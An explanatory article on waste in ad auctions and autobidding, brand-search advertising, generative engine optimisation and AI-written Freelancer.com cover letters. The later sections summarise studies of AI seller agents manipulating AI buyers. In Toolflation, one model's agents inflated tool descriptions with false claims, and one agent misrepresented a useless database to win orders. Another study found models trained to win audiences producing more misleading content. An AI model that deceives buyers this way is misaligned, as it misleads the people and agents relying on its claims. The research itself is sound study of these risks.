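Only the winner pays in an ad auction, unlike in an all-pay contest, and the payment is a transfer to the platform or publisher. But resources can still go to waste in three ways. A less suitable advertiser may win, so its ad is shown to the wrong person. The ad may reach the right person but only take a sale from a rival, or be credited with a sale the advertiser would have made anyway. And advertisers spend money on bidding tools and the people who run them.

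Advertisers' spending on bidding tools is partly useful, because a tool that better predicts who will buy a product also puts ads in front of people who want it. But in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, a tool can also save the advertiser money by guessing the lowest bid that would win. That saving comes out of the publisher's income, so paying for better guesses is rent-seeking. There seems to be no public estimate of how much advertisers spend on either kind of prediction.

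### How return targets can halve the value of the ads

Showing ads to the wrong people is the problem theorists have studied most. Suppose a piano shop and a bicycle shop compete for two ad slots, one on a page about music and one on a page about cycling. Each shop has told its autobidder to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the slots it wins are worth to the shop.

| | Music page | Cycling page |
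|---|---|---|
| Value to the piano shop | $100 | $1 |
| Value to the bicycle shop | $1 | $100 |
| Piano shop's bid (101 times value) | $10,100 | $101 |
| Bicycle shop's bid (equal to value) | $1 | $100 |
| Price the piano shop pays | $1 | $100 |

The piano shop wins both slots and pays $101 for $101 of value, so it meets its target exactly. The bicycle shop could win the cycling page only by paying $101 for a slot worth $100, which would break its target. Neither autobidder can do better, so this is an equilibrium. The slots produce $101 of value instead of the $200 they would produce if each shop won the slot on its own page.

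A shop trying to maximise profit would never pay $100 for a slot worth $1, but the autobidder does because its target applies to the total, and the bargain on the music page covers the loss on the cycling page. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general version of this example, in which total value falls towards half the best possible as the gap between the two pages grows. The same market also has a good equilibrium, in which both shops bid 100 times their values and each wins its own page and pays $100 for it.

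*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) gives an example of a page with five slots for product ads. One seller has a product worth $5 in any slot and four others worth almost nothing, while its rival has several products worth $1 each. The first seller can take all five slots for $1 each, because the value of its one good product covers the total price. The page then produces about $5 of value when it could have produced $9.

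Total value in markets like the piano shop's can't fall below half of the best possible value. The best possible value is the sum of two parts, *R* and *M*. *R* is the value of the slots that the right advertiser wins in equilibrium, and *M* is the value that the other slots would have had for the advertisers who should have won them. An autobidder with only a return target has no reason to bid less than a slot is worth, so whoever wins a misplaced slot pays at least what it was worth to the right advertiser. Total payments are therefore at least *M*. No advertiser pays more than the value it receives, so the total value achieved is also at least *M*. It is also at least *R*, since it includes the value of the correctly assigned slots. The larger of *R* and *M* is at least half their sum, so the total value achieved is at least half of the best possible value.

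Three Google researchers proved a more general version of this result in 2019. With budgets, theorists count an advertiser's value only up to the amount of its budget, a measure called liquid welfare. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) still uses the result as its baseline, since even the worst equilibrium keeps at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. The guarantee depends on the type of auction:

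| Auction | Share of the best total that is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% |
| First-price, all advertisers maximise value | 50% |
| First-price, some advertisers maximise profit | 46% |
| Randomised, two bidders | 53% |
| Second-price, with minimum prices of at least 80% of each advertiser's value | 83% |
| Generalised second-price, several slots | None |

*Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) introduced the randomised auction, which sometimes gives the slot to the second-highest bidder when the two highest bids are close. Mehta also proved that the advantage of any such truthful auction disappears as the number of bidders grows, if the auction treats all bidders alike and uses only their bids.

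Minimum prices are more effective. If the platform can predict what each page is worth to each shop and charges at least 80% of that, the piano shop has to pay $80 for the music page. It would then pay $180 for both pages, which are worth only $101 to it, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

These percentages are not estimates of how much value real markets lose. A market could lose 1% or 40% and still meet the 50% guarantee. The proof also takes the advertisers' valuations as given, so if an autobidder credits an ad with $100 for a sale that would have happened anyway, the theory counts the $100 as value. The theory usually leaves out the people who see the ads. Aggarwal and colleagues report that once a model includes costs to users, the ordinary second-price guarantee can vanish.

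Advertisers might also try to improve their results by giving their autobidders a false target. Earlier work found that this could help, but it compared the best result of lying with the worst result of telling the truth. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the two worst results and the two best results. On either comparison, advertisers in a second-price auction gain nothing by setting a target cost per sale below what they would accept. For autobidders that use the same multiple for all their bids, the proof covers only two advertisers.

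### Bids that never settle

Guarantees that hold at an equilibrium are less useful if the bids never reach one. Autobidders keep adjusting to one another, and each adjustment changes the prices the others face.

Anagnostides and colleagues study a simple rule in which an autobidder raises its multiple when it has received more value than it paid for, and lowers it when it has paid too much. In one example, two shops each value their own page at $2 and the other's at $1, and both start with the same multiple *m*. Each wins its own page and pays *m* dollars, then updates its multiple to

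```
new m  =  m * exp(h * (2 - m))
```

where *h* sets the size of the adjustment. If *h* is small, *m* settles at 2. If *h* is about 1.1, a multiple of 1 leads to 3, which leads back to 1, so each shop pays $1 and $3 in turn for a page worth $2. Above about 1.6, the model can become chaotic, with bids that are very hard to predict for more than a short time.

In this example, the chaos doesn't reduce total value, because each shop always wins the right page and still pays about $2 on average. But in another example, with a single autobidder and minimum prices, chaos pushes both average value and the platform's average revenue well below their stable levels.

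Both examples need large adjustments, and the first stops being chaotic if the autobidders never bid below value. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also built a market in which bids change smoothly and can imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. This market does not need large adjustments, but its construction is elaborate. The result shows that chaos is possible under a very simple bidding rule, but not how often it occurs on real platforms.

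Another 2026 result concerns each advertiser's regret, which is the difference between what its bidding algorithm achieved and the best it could have achieved in hindsight, given the other bids. A single autobidder in a stable market can keep its regret to roughly the square root of the number of auctions. Over a million auctions, that is a loss on the order of 0.1%.

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, prove that no fast method can guarantee every bidder low regret while keeping them all within their budgets or return targets. They show that a bidder whose multiple keeps swinging must have high regret, so if every bidder has low regret, the multiples must be fairly steady. Steady multiples can be used to find an approximate equilibrium. But finding one belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve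 in general. A fast method that always gave every bidder low regret would therefore solve those problems too. The result holds even if the platform coordinates all the autobidders.

The proof shows that hard markets exist, but not how common they are. Yang and colleagues simulated a market with only three bidders, in which several widely used kinds of algorithm cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. But they also cite earlier work in which bids settle when advertisers' values are independent and some further conditions hold.

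High regret is a loss for the advertiser, but it isn't necessarily waste, because a rival may gain what the advertiser misses. Earlier papers also proved that when all bidders use certain gradient-based algorithms, total value is at least half the best possible, even if their bids never settle. A platform may therefore be able to guarantee a tolerable result for advertisers as a group without being able to promise each one a good result.

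### Algorithms that settle on low bids

Some learning algorithms drift towards bidding below the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two algorithms bid repeatedly, in steps of five cents, for an item worth $1 to each. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each possible bid, usually chooses the highest-scoring one and sometimes tries another at random. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. By the end, bids in second-price auctions had risen to the competitive level of 95 cents, but bids in first-price auctions averaged only 24 cents.

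Suppose both algorithms are bidding 20 cents and one of them tries 40. The other starts losing and experiments with new bids. In a first-price auction, the winner learns that it could pay less by bidding just above its rival, so it lowers its bid and both often end up bidding low again. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower that bid.

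Banchio and Skrzypacz found that low bids disappeared when the auction revealed the lowest bid that would have won. The algorithms could then work out what every other bid would have earned, and they learned that returning to a lower bid would have lost them the auction. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions.

The main objection is that advertising platforms don't use this kind of algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares Q-learning and other learning algorithms with budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions and is much closer to what platforms use. With pacing, first-price auctions brought in more revenue than second-price ones. With Q-learning and constant values, the closest case to Banchio and Skrzypacz's, the type of auction had almost no effect on revenue.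 The number of bidders mattered far more, changing average revenue by about 11% in that case and by 18% to 27% with pacing.

Rawat also warns that pacing can look like collusion. An advertiser whose budget would run out by noon might bid 50 cents for a slot worth $1 to make the money last all day. A regulator who saw only the bids might suspect a cartel.

Both studies are simulations, because platforms keep most of their auction data private. Low bids mostly move money from publishers to advertisers. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, the two bidders value the item equally, so no value is lost whoever wins and whatever the price.

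### Advertising that only moves customers

The auctions might work perfectly and still sell ads that achieve very little. Clear early evidence came from eBay, which used to buy ads on searches for its own name. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported a large experiment on these ads in 2015 and found them ineffective. People searching for eBay's name could click its free link instead.

Many advertisers ignored the result. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used five years of bidding data to study how firms responded after the press reported the result. Among firms in eBay's position, with no rivals advertising on their names, only 11% stopped buying ads on their own names. Firms also didn't start running more experiments of their own.

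A brand benefits more from advertising on searches for its own name when rivals advertise there too. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* measures this using changes in how Bing placed ads. Rivals took 1–2% of a brand's search traffic when the brand held the top ad, and 6–15% when it didn't. The top ad therefore kept between 40 and 140 of every 1,000 people searching for the brand from clicking on a rival. The brand also pays when people who would have used its free link click on the ad. Rivals gain less than these figures suggest, because few of the clicks they take lead to an immediate purchase.

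Firms that bid on brand names in search ads are competing for customers who have already named the company they want. If no firm advertised on another's name, none would need to defend its own. Autobidders may draw firms into this contest without the firms deciding to enter it. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that Google's looser keyword matching leads advertisers to bid on competitors' names unintentionally, and that Google's automated Performance Max campaigns include the advertiser's own name by default.

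Haus' *When Is Branded Search Worth the Investment?* (2025) analyzed experiments with ads that brands ran on Google searches for their own names. It found a significant increase in sales for 82% of brands facing strong competition from rival ads, and for 35% of those facing little. Haus sells this kind of measurement, and it used a fairly low bar for significance, a more than 80% chance that the true effect was above zero.

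The analysis also shows how an autobidder can overestimate the return on ads. Of every 100 sales that Google credited to the ads, about 37 would not have happened without them when competition was strong, and 9 when it was weak. If the platform reports $1,000 of sales from $100 of ads, the autobidder records a tenfold return in both cases. But the ads added $370 of sales in the first case and only $90, less than the ads cost, in the second. Haus points out that Google's bidding software doesn't take this difference into account. The software may even bid more for existing customers, who buy more often but are less influenced by the ads.

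Some of the additional sales aren't new to the brand either. Among brands that also sold through Amazon, own-name ads raised sales on the brand's own site by 3.1% on average and lowered its Amazon sales by 1.9%. Part of the ad spending therefore moved customers from Amazon to the brand's own site, which sold the same products.

The payments for own-name ads are still transfers to the search engine, but the ads can harm customers indirectly. In *Market Effects of Sponsored Search Auctions*, Motta and Penta (2026) model two established firms and find that each wins the auction for its own name and that its ad pushes the rival's free link out of view. Some customers then see only one option, so both firms can raise their prices. Advertising on a rival's name can be beneficial in their model if the advertiser is an unknown newcomer that the search engine doesn't list and enough customers look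 beyond the top link.

Firms could avoid the expense by agreeing not to bid on each other's names, but these agreements may be illegal. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that the contact-lens seller 1-800 Contacts had broken antitrust law by making such agreements with competitors. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2021 because it saw no evidence that the agreements had raised prices.

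Ads on shopping sites also compete with free listings. In an experiment at Flipkart, a large Indian marketplace, sponsored electronics did worse than the free listings they displaced, but sponsored clothing did better, according to *The Impact of “Retail Media” on Online Marketplaces*. So paying for a place isn't always a sign of a poor match.

The strongest evidence of a real loss comes from another shopping site, which hid all its search ads from 3% of visitors. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* reports that the ads took sales from free listings and reduced the total number of purchases. The site earned more from the ads than it lost in commission, so it had a financial reason to keep showing them.

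## Seller agents writing for buyer agents

Sellers can also compete for customers without buying ads, by changing what their pages say. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means rewriting a text so that an AI system is more likely to select, recommend or cite it. The system may be a chatbot answering a question, a shopping assistant or an agent looking for a software tool. Sellers can use a language model to do this rewriting, in which case one model writes the listing and another decides whether to buy.

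Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and reported visibility gains of up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains what that figure measures. Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5 five web pages with each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, with earlier passages counting for more. The page was always among the five, so the experiment didn't test whether a search engine would have found it. The five shares add up to 100%, so any gain for one page comes from the others.

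### When the number of choices is fixed

The same is true of listings that compete for a fixed number of orders. Suppose ten equally good tools share 1,000 orders a month, each worth $1 in profit, and a rewrite makes a listing twice as attractive to buyers' agents. If orders follow the Tullock formula at *r* = 1, the sellers get:

| Sellers that have rewritten | Orders for each that has | Orders for each that hasn't |
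|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 182 | 91 |
| 5 | 133 | 67 |
| 9 | 105 | 53 |
| 10 | 100 | – |

The first seller to rewrite gains 82 orders, but once all ten have done it, each is back to the 100 orders it started with. The tenth seller still benefits from rewriting, because its orders rise from 53 to 100. If a rewrite costs $20 a month, the ten sellers together spend $200 a month without gaining any orders, a dissipation rate of 20%.

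In *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), a language model read up to ten documents for each query and cited or recommended them in order. The experiment covered about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. As the experimenters raised the number of documents using the same rewriting method from one to ten, the average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero for the two best methods. The gain with ten adopters is low partly because ten documents can't all move up the same list.

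The initial gains were small. The best method, putting a summary at the top of the document, moved a retail listing up by 0.36 places on average. Placing the listing first in the material the model read moved it up by 2.77 places. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement.

Those rewrites came from GPT-4o mini, and newer models do better. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) matched each of 13,746 shopping requests with ten Amazon listings and gave several models a one-sentence instruction to make a listing rank higher. Averaged over five ranking models, rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a listing by a little over half a place, while those by GPT-4o mini lowered it by about a third of a place. Bagga and colleagues rewrote only one listing at a time, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain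 if competing sellers rewrote their listings too.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) varied the share of optimised rival pages from none to 80%. For every standard rewriting method, the rewritten pages lost visibility as that share rose. At 80%, pages rewritten with a single simple method did worse than an untouched page did when no rivals were optimised.

Rewriting can also hurt a page at the search stage, before the model reads it. Martinez describes a test in which a search system first had to find each document, and rewriting the body text reduced final citations by about 6%. Evidence from real websites is limited. On one site that rewrote some of its pages, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew.

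### The Toolflation experiment

If the ten tools are equally good, the only loss is the effort spent rewriting. If they differ, rewriting can also hide the differences from buyers. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested this in September 2026 with real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. They took ten tools for each platform from Apify, an online store.

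For each platform, they chose 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about each, such as a product's price or an account's follower count, which made 360 questions. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account and recorded which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% and the second best 83%, while four could answer none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would have succeeded 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

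The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol). For each question, the buyer saw ten descriptions of up to 300 characters, in a new random order, and had to commit to one tool. It saw no brand names, prices or usage figures.

Each tool had its own seller agent. The agent received a description of the inputs the tool accepted, a real sample of its output, every rival's description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round, but not the questions. Its instructions were to get selected more often in the next round, and they mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration. Tang and colleagues tried five seller models, and all ten sellers in a market ran the same one. Combining two platforms, two buyers and five seller models gave 20 markets, and in each the sellers had 19 chances to rewrite their descriptions.

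In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up claiming more kinds of data than the vendors' originals. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation. They counted a claim as unsupported if the data was missing from the sample given to the seller. The original Amazon descriptions averaged about 0.5 unsupported claims. After the last rewrite, Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions averaged 4.7, and no other model's averaged more than 0.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the counting, but Claude Opus 5 checked a random subset of its decisions and agreed with at least 97% of them.

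The table shows averages over the last five rounds. Where the two buyers' success rates differed, it gives both.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share of choices (Amazon, Instagram) | Buyer success, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63%, 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70%, 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49%, 65% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
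| Grok 4.6 | 47%, 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21%, 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11%, 16% | 29–31% | 40% |

Under four of the five models, buyers' success ended higher than it began in 11 of 16 markets and no more than seven points lower in the rest. The longer lists of data often helped buyers identify the capable tools, even though some of the claims were wrong.

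The most capable tool still lost at least ten points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, its share fell from 63% to 21%. Buyers did about as well as before because the tools they switched to could also answer their questions. This shift is mostly a transfer between sellers, although it weakens the reward for building the most capable tool. These shares are averages across buyers, and individual buyers sometimes differed widely. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the most capable tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

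With Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers, average buyer success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the descriptions were nearly the same. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with a sentence copied from the product-data tool. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61–79% of questions, and because the list order was random, their choices were close to random.

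One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details that could answer none of the 360 questions. It got no orders while its agent described it accurately. When the agent began presenting it as a product-data tool, buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice returned to the accurate description, and both times orders stopped until it resumed the false one.

Sellers therefore gained by exaggerating, yet four of the five models mostly did not exaggerate. A small change in instructions was enough to restrain the fifth, Gemini. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only data that their tool returns. Buyer success over rounds five to nine was 94%, compared with 41% without that sentence and 30% with an instruction that stressed revenue. But the vendor writes these instructions and may have no reason to require honesty.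 Tang and colleagues also cite other simulations in which merchant agents invented product features despite instructions to be honest.

Agents in real markets would run on different models and follow different instructions. The experiment doesn't show how many exaggerating sellers it takes to make descriptions useless, or whether restrained models would start to exaggerate after losing orders to those sellers.

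### A hundred websites over sixty days

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much smaller loss in a larger market. Its simulation, WildRegistry, has 100 websites, each with an agent that supplies a short profile of the site. A user's agent chooses a few sites from the profiles alone, receives documents from them and writes an answer that cites the useful ones. The simulation replays real requests that people and programs sent to a search service over six months, in their original order. The main run covers 60 active days.

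Ten of the sites could revise their profiles between days. Each saw only its own record, which listed the requests it had won and whether the answers cited its documents. A site could add claims whether or not its record supported them.

After 60 days, the ten sites had 48.6% more exposure, measured by how prominently answers cited them. The user agent's choice of sites scored 50.66 out of 100 for quality, compared with 51.91 when profiles were fixed. Profiles hardly changed in the last 20 days, so the market seems to have settled in this worse state.

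Gains in exposure are a transfer between sites, but the drop in relevance is a loss to the user. Suppose a site's new profile moves a quarter of an answer's citation weight to that site from another. If the new material rates 1 on a relevance scale of 0 to 3 and the old rated 3, the answer's average relevance falls by half a point. If the ratings were reversed, the user would gain.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In two repeat runs, quality was 0.40 and 1.15 points below the same baseline. A less restricted method of rewriting profiles increased the gap to 2.23 points. That is still far smaller than the collapse in the Gemini markets, possibly because 90 of the 100 sites never changed their profiles.

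### Rewarding delivery

Guo and colleagues' remedy uses something the platform can observe, which is what happened after earlier choices. It has two parts.

1. **Credit.** Before the user's agent chooses, the platform looks for similar past requests. If an answer to one of them cited a site's documents, and their titles also suit the new request, the platform attaches that record to the site's profile.
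2. **Withhold.** After the agent chooses, the platform removes any site that has revised its profile, won at least two comparable requests and never had a document cited for them. It fills at most one of the empty places, using the next candidate with a past citation.

For a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, the user's agent picked Academia.edu, which had added research and sustainability to its profile. Answers to similar requests had never cited the site. The platform replaced it with the *Guardian*, whose documents had helped answer an earlier question about Spanish golf courses, and the quality score for the history question rose from 75.7 to 81.9.

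| 60-day run | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites revise their profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| With Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| With Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| With both | 52.80 | 7.34 |

Most of the effect comes from Credit. Withhold can remove a poor choice but gives little guidance on what should replace it. When both were used, the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure, and the share of their claims not backed by delivery ended 43.8% lower. Credit brings a site more requests on subjects it has served well. Those requests give the site's agent more evidence for accurate claims, which compete for the limited space in the profile.

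This works only if the platform keeps detailed records. When Guo and colleagues condensed the same history into a single reputation score and re-ranked sites by it, quality fell by another 2.24 points. The simulation also has no new sites, which would have no record to earn credit from. Because Withhold applies only to revised profiles, a site that exaggerated from its first day would escape it.

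### Rewarding facts the source supports

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, proposes checking the text itself. Its mechanism compares each page with its previous version and gives credit, up to a limit, for facts that the rewrite makes more prominent and that the old version supports. It subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which rises with the size of the edit and its resemblance to known tricks. It then places pages with lower final scores earlier in the material the model reads. For example, a page for earphones earns credit for giving more prominence to an eight-hour battery life that the old version mentioned, but not for adding "industry-leading".

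In one set of shopping tests, the mechanism cut the visibility of rewritten pages by 14.4%, leaving them 2.2% more visible than before any rewriting. Removing suspicious pages outright cut visibility by 50.2% but left the pages 50.8% less visible than before rewriting. Across nine combinations of data and answering model, the mechanism kept creators' exposure within 5% of where it started. Readers benefited only slightly, however. On a scale of 0 to 1, the shopping answers averaged 0.520 for quality, compared with 0.506 to 0.515 under three simpler defences.

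Xu and colleagues also told the sellers how the rule worked. The sellers' attempts to exploit it made the mechanism less effective, but it still did much better than just warning the answering model about manipulation. Sellers can earn more credit by bringing out more real facts, which also helps readers. In another test, a seller created a separate page to back up its invented claims. Many of these went undetected when the platform checked them against that page, so the mechanism checks only against the seller's earlier version. It can catch false claims added in a rewrite, but not those already in the earlier version. A new page can't earn credit because it has no earlier version.

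Delivery records avoid that problem, and they led to higher selection quality when Guo and colleagues tried both mechanisms in WildRegistry. In a 30-day test where sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles, selection quality was 50.94 with no mechanism, 51.42 with credit for supported facts and 51.97 with credit for delivery. The adapting sites' exposure fell from 6.94 to 4.66 with credit for supported facts and to 5.42 with credit for delivery.

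An easier defence is to tell the ranking model to mark down listings that look misleading. Bagga and colleagues found that this penalised overt tricks. When they had an optimiser search for rewrites that would rank well without being flagged, most of its attempts drifted towards plain, factual prose. But a ranking model that has only the text can't check whether a plausible claim is true. For example, the contact database in the Toolflation market listed prices, ratings and stock levels, as an honest product-data tool might.

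### Models trained to win an audience

The sellers in the Toolflation markets had no special training for the task. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win. For each product, the model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning pitch. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts, and had GPT-4o check the models' output for false or misleading content.

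| Share of texts flagged | Before training | After training (two methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3%, 1.4% |
| Misleading sales claims, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Election disinformation, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5%, 6.6% |

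The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the paper's summary is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's rate on the same task fell. In sales, Llama produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand. One of its misleading pitches described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material.

The trained Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, and real people comparing the two chose it 56.2% of the time. Qwen's misleading claims increased but its sales hardly improved, so the extra deception did not always win customers. With a second set of simulated audiences, misleading sales claims and populist election messages still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model less honest, but in these tests the effect was usually small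 and depended on the model and the audience.

### Cheap rewrites and lost information

Rewriting costs very little. Tang and colleagues' sellers took 4,920 turns, including reruns, for about $239, or about five cents a turn. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 1.1 cents a turn, so a full round of rewriting by ten sellers cost roughly 11 cents. On Amazon, buyer success fell from 89% to 30%, or about 210 fewer successful answers a round. If each of those answers is worth more than about a twentieth of a cent, the buyers lost more than the sellers spent.

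The dissipation rate includes only the 11 cents. The larger loss is that descriptions stop helping buyers choose, much as cover letters can stop helping employers. Writing a false description costs no more than writing a true one, which corresponds to σ = 0 in Frankel and Kartik's signalling model. Buyers also pay for useless tools, but most of that payment is a transfer to sellers.

All these results about competing sellers come from simulations. El and Zou argue that simulated customers may be fairly realistic when the real buyer is also a language model. But the simulations leave out several things that could make the losses smaller or larger.

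Tang and colleagues told buyers that all tools cost the same and barred sellers from mentioning cost, so that only the descriptions could affect the choice. With prices, the damage could be worse, as in George Akerlof's theory of markets where buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a good tool costs 3 cents to run and gives an answer worth 5 cents, while a useless one costs 1 cent to run. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and think half the tools are good, will pay at most 2.5 cents for an answer. The good tool's seller can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market, although the tool would have created 2 cents of value with every answer.

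Reputation could discourage exaggeration or help it succeed. Vendor names or reviews might have quickly exposed the contact database, but the buyers in Toolflation saw neither. They also saw no usage figures, which might have helped a tool that won early orders by exaggerating to keep winning them.

Repeat purchase is probably the most important omission. Every question in the Toolflation markets went to a buyer with no memory of earlier failures. Suppose ten tools have identical descriptions and only two of them work. A buyer without memory fails 80% of the time, however long it keeps buying. A buyer that remembers its failures and tries a different tool after each one fails fewer than three times on average before finding a tool that works, which it can then keep using. Memory helps less when a buyer needs a tool only once, or when a failed seller can return under a new name.

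## AI-written cover letters on Freelancer.com

The evidence on sellers who write for AI buyers comes from simulations, but real records exist of people using AI to sell their own work. Freelancer.com is an online market where employers hire workers for short digital jobs, such as building a website. An employer posts a description and a budget, and each interested worker submits a price and a short proposal, which works like a cover letter. The platform ranks applications mainly by the workers' past record, and the employer picks one worker or nobody. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes the economist Anaïs Galdin as saying that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

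In April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes a proposal in one click, using the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans can use it, and employers can't see who has used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They asked whether employers used cover letters to judge workers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and whether employers still did afterward.

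### What a good letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about customisation, such as whether the worker understood the goal of the job and had a plan for it. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Customisation counted double, but a letter scored nothing for it if it was more than 96% identical to another letter by the same worker. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

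In that period, a letter one standard deviation better (about three points) raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a price cut of about $26. Employers cared mostly about customisation, as a similar improvement in general quality was worth less than $7. Letters that took longer to write were better, even among letters by the same worker. Hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. So the letters seem to have worked as a costly signal, although most took less than two minutes to write.

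By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9. Raising a letter's score by one standard deviation now helped a bid only as much as cutting its price by about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the effect of each extra point fell by almost two-thirds. Better letters no longer predicted five-star ratings. The time spent on a letter still did, but employers can't observe it, and among letters written with the tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

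These comparisons use real hiring decisions, but they can't isolate the effect of the letters because AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from the model.

### Working back from prices to ability

In the model, a worker chooses a price *b* and an amount of writing effort *e* to maximise

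```
P(b, e) * (b - k)  -  C(e, a)
```

Here *P* is the chance of getting the job, *k* is the lowest payment the worker would accept, and *C* is the cost of writing the letter, which is lower for workers of higher ability *a*. As in any contest, the losers bear this cost too.

Suppose a worker asks for $140 and has a 2% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar on the price lowers that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Asking for one dollar more would bring in an extra 2 cents on average but lose 0.02% of the worker's gain from the job. If $140 is the best price, these two amounts are equal, so the gain is $100 and *k* is the remaining $40. Now suppose one more minute of writing would raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 20 cents. If the worker stops there, another minute must cost them about 20 cents. A worker who keeps writing longer in the same position must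 find writing easier, and so has higher ability in the model.

Galdin and Silbert applied this reasoning to the whole market in five steps:

1. They estimated how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on price, effort, reputation, country and how soon the worker found the job post.
2. They used each worker's price to infer *k*, and each worker's effort to infer ability.
3. They calculated what an employer should conclude about ability, on average, from a letter with a given score.
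4. They estimated from employers' choices how much they would pay for ability.
5. They removed the letters, let workers choose new prices, and had employers judge each worker by the average ability of similar workers.

Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in ability at about $52. Reputation, country and arrival time together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without cover letters employers have little information about how able a worker is. More able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, which makes it harder for them to compete on price.

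"Ability" here means only the ability that makes writing a letter easier. It helped predict five-star ratings, which suggests that it is related to the quality of the work. Less convincingly, more than a quarter of workers have negative costs in the model, as if they would pay to do the job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers building a reputation for later jobs, which the model leaves out because it covers only one job at a time.

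### A market without letters

The results combine observed data with simulations of a hypothetical market. In the table, surplus means what workers or employers gain from the market after their costs.

| Result | Change | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut worth as much as a better letter | $25.67 to $14.85 | Estimated from real hiring decisions |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 to 1.08 minutes | Observed |
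| Average winning price | $113 to $108 | Observed |
| Average winning price | $108 to $103 (−5%) | Simulated |
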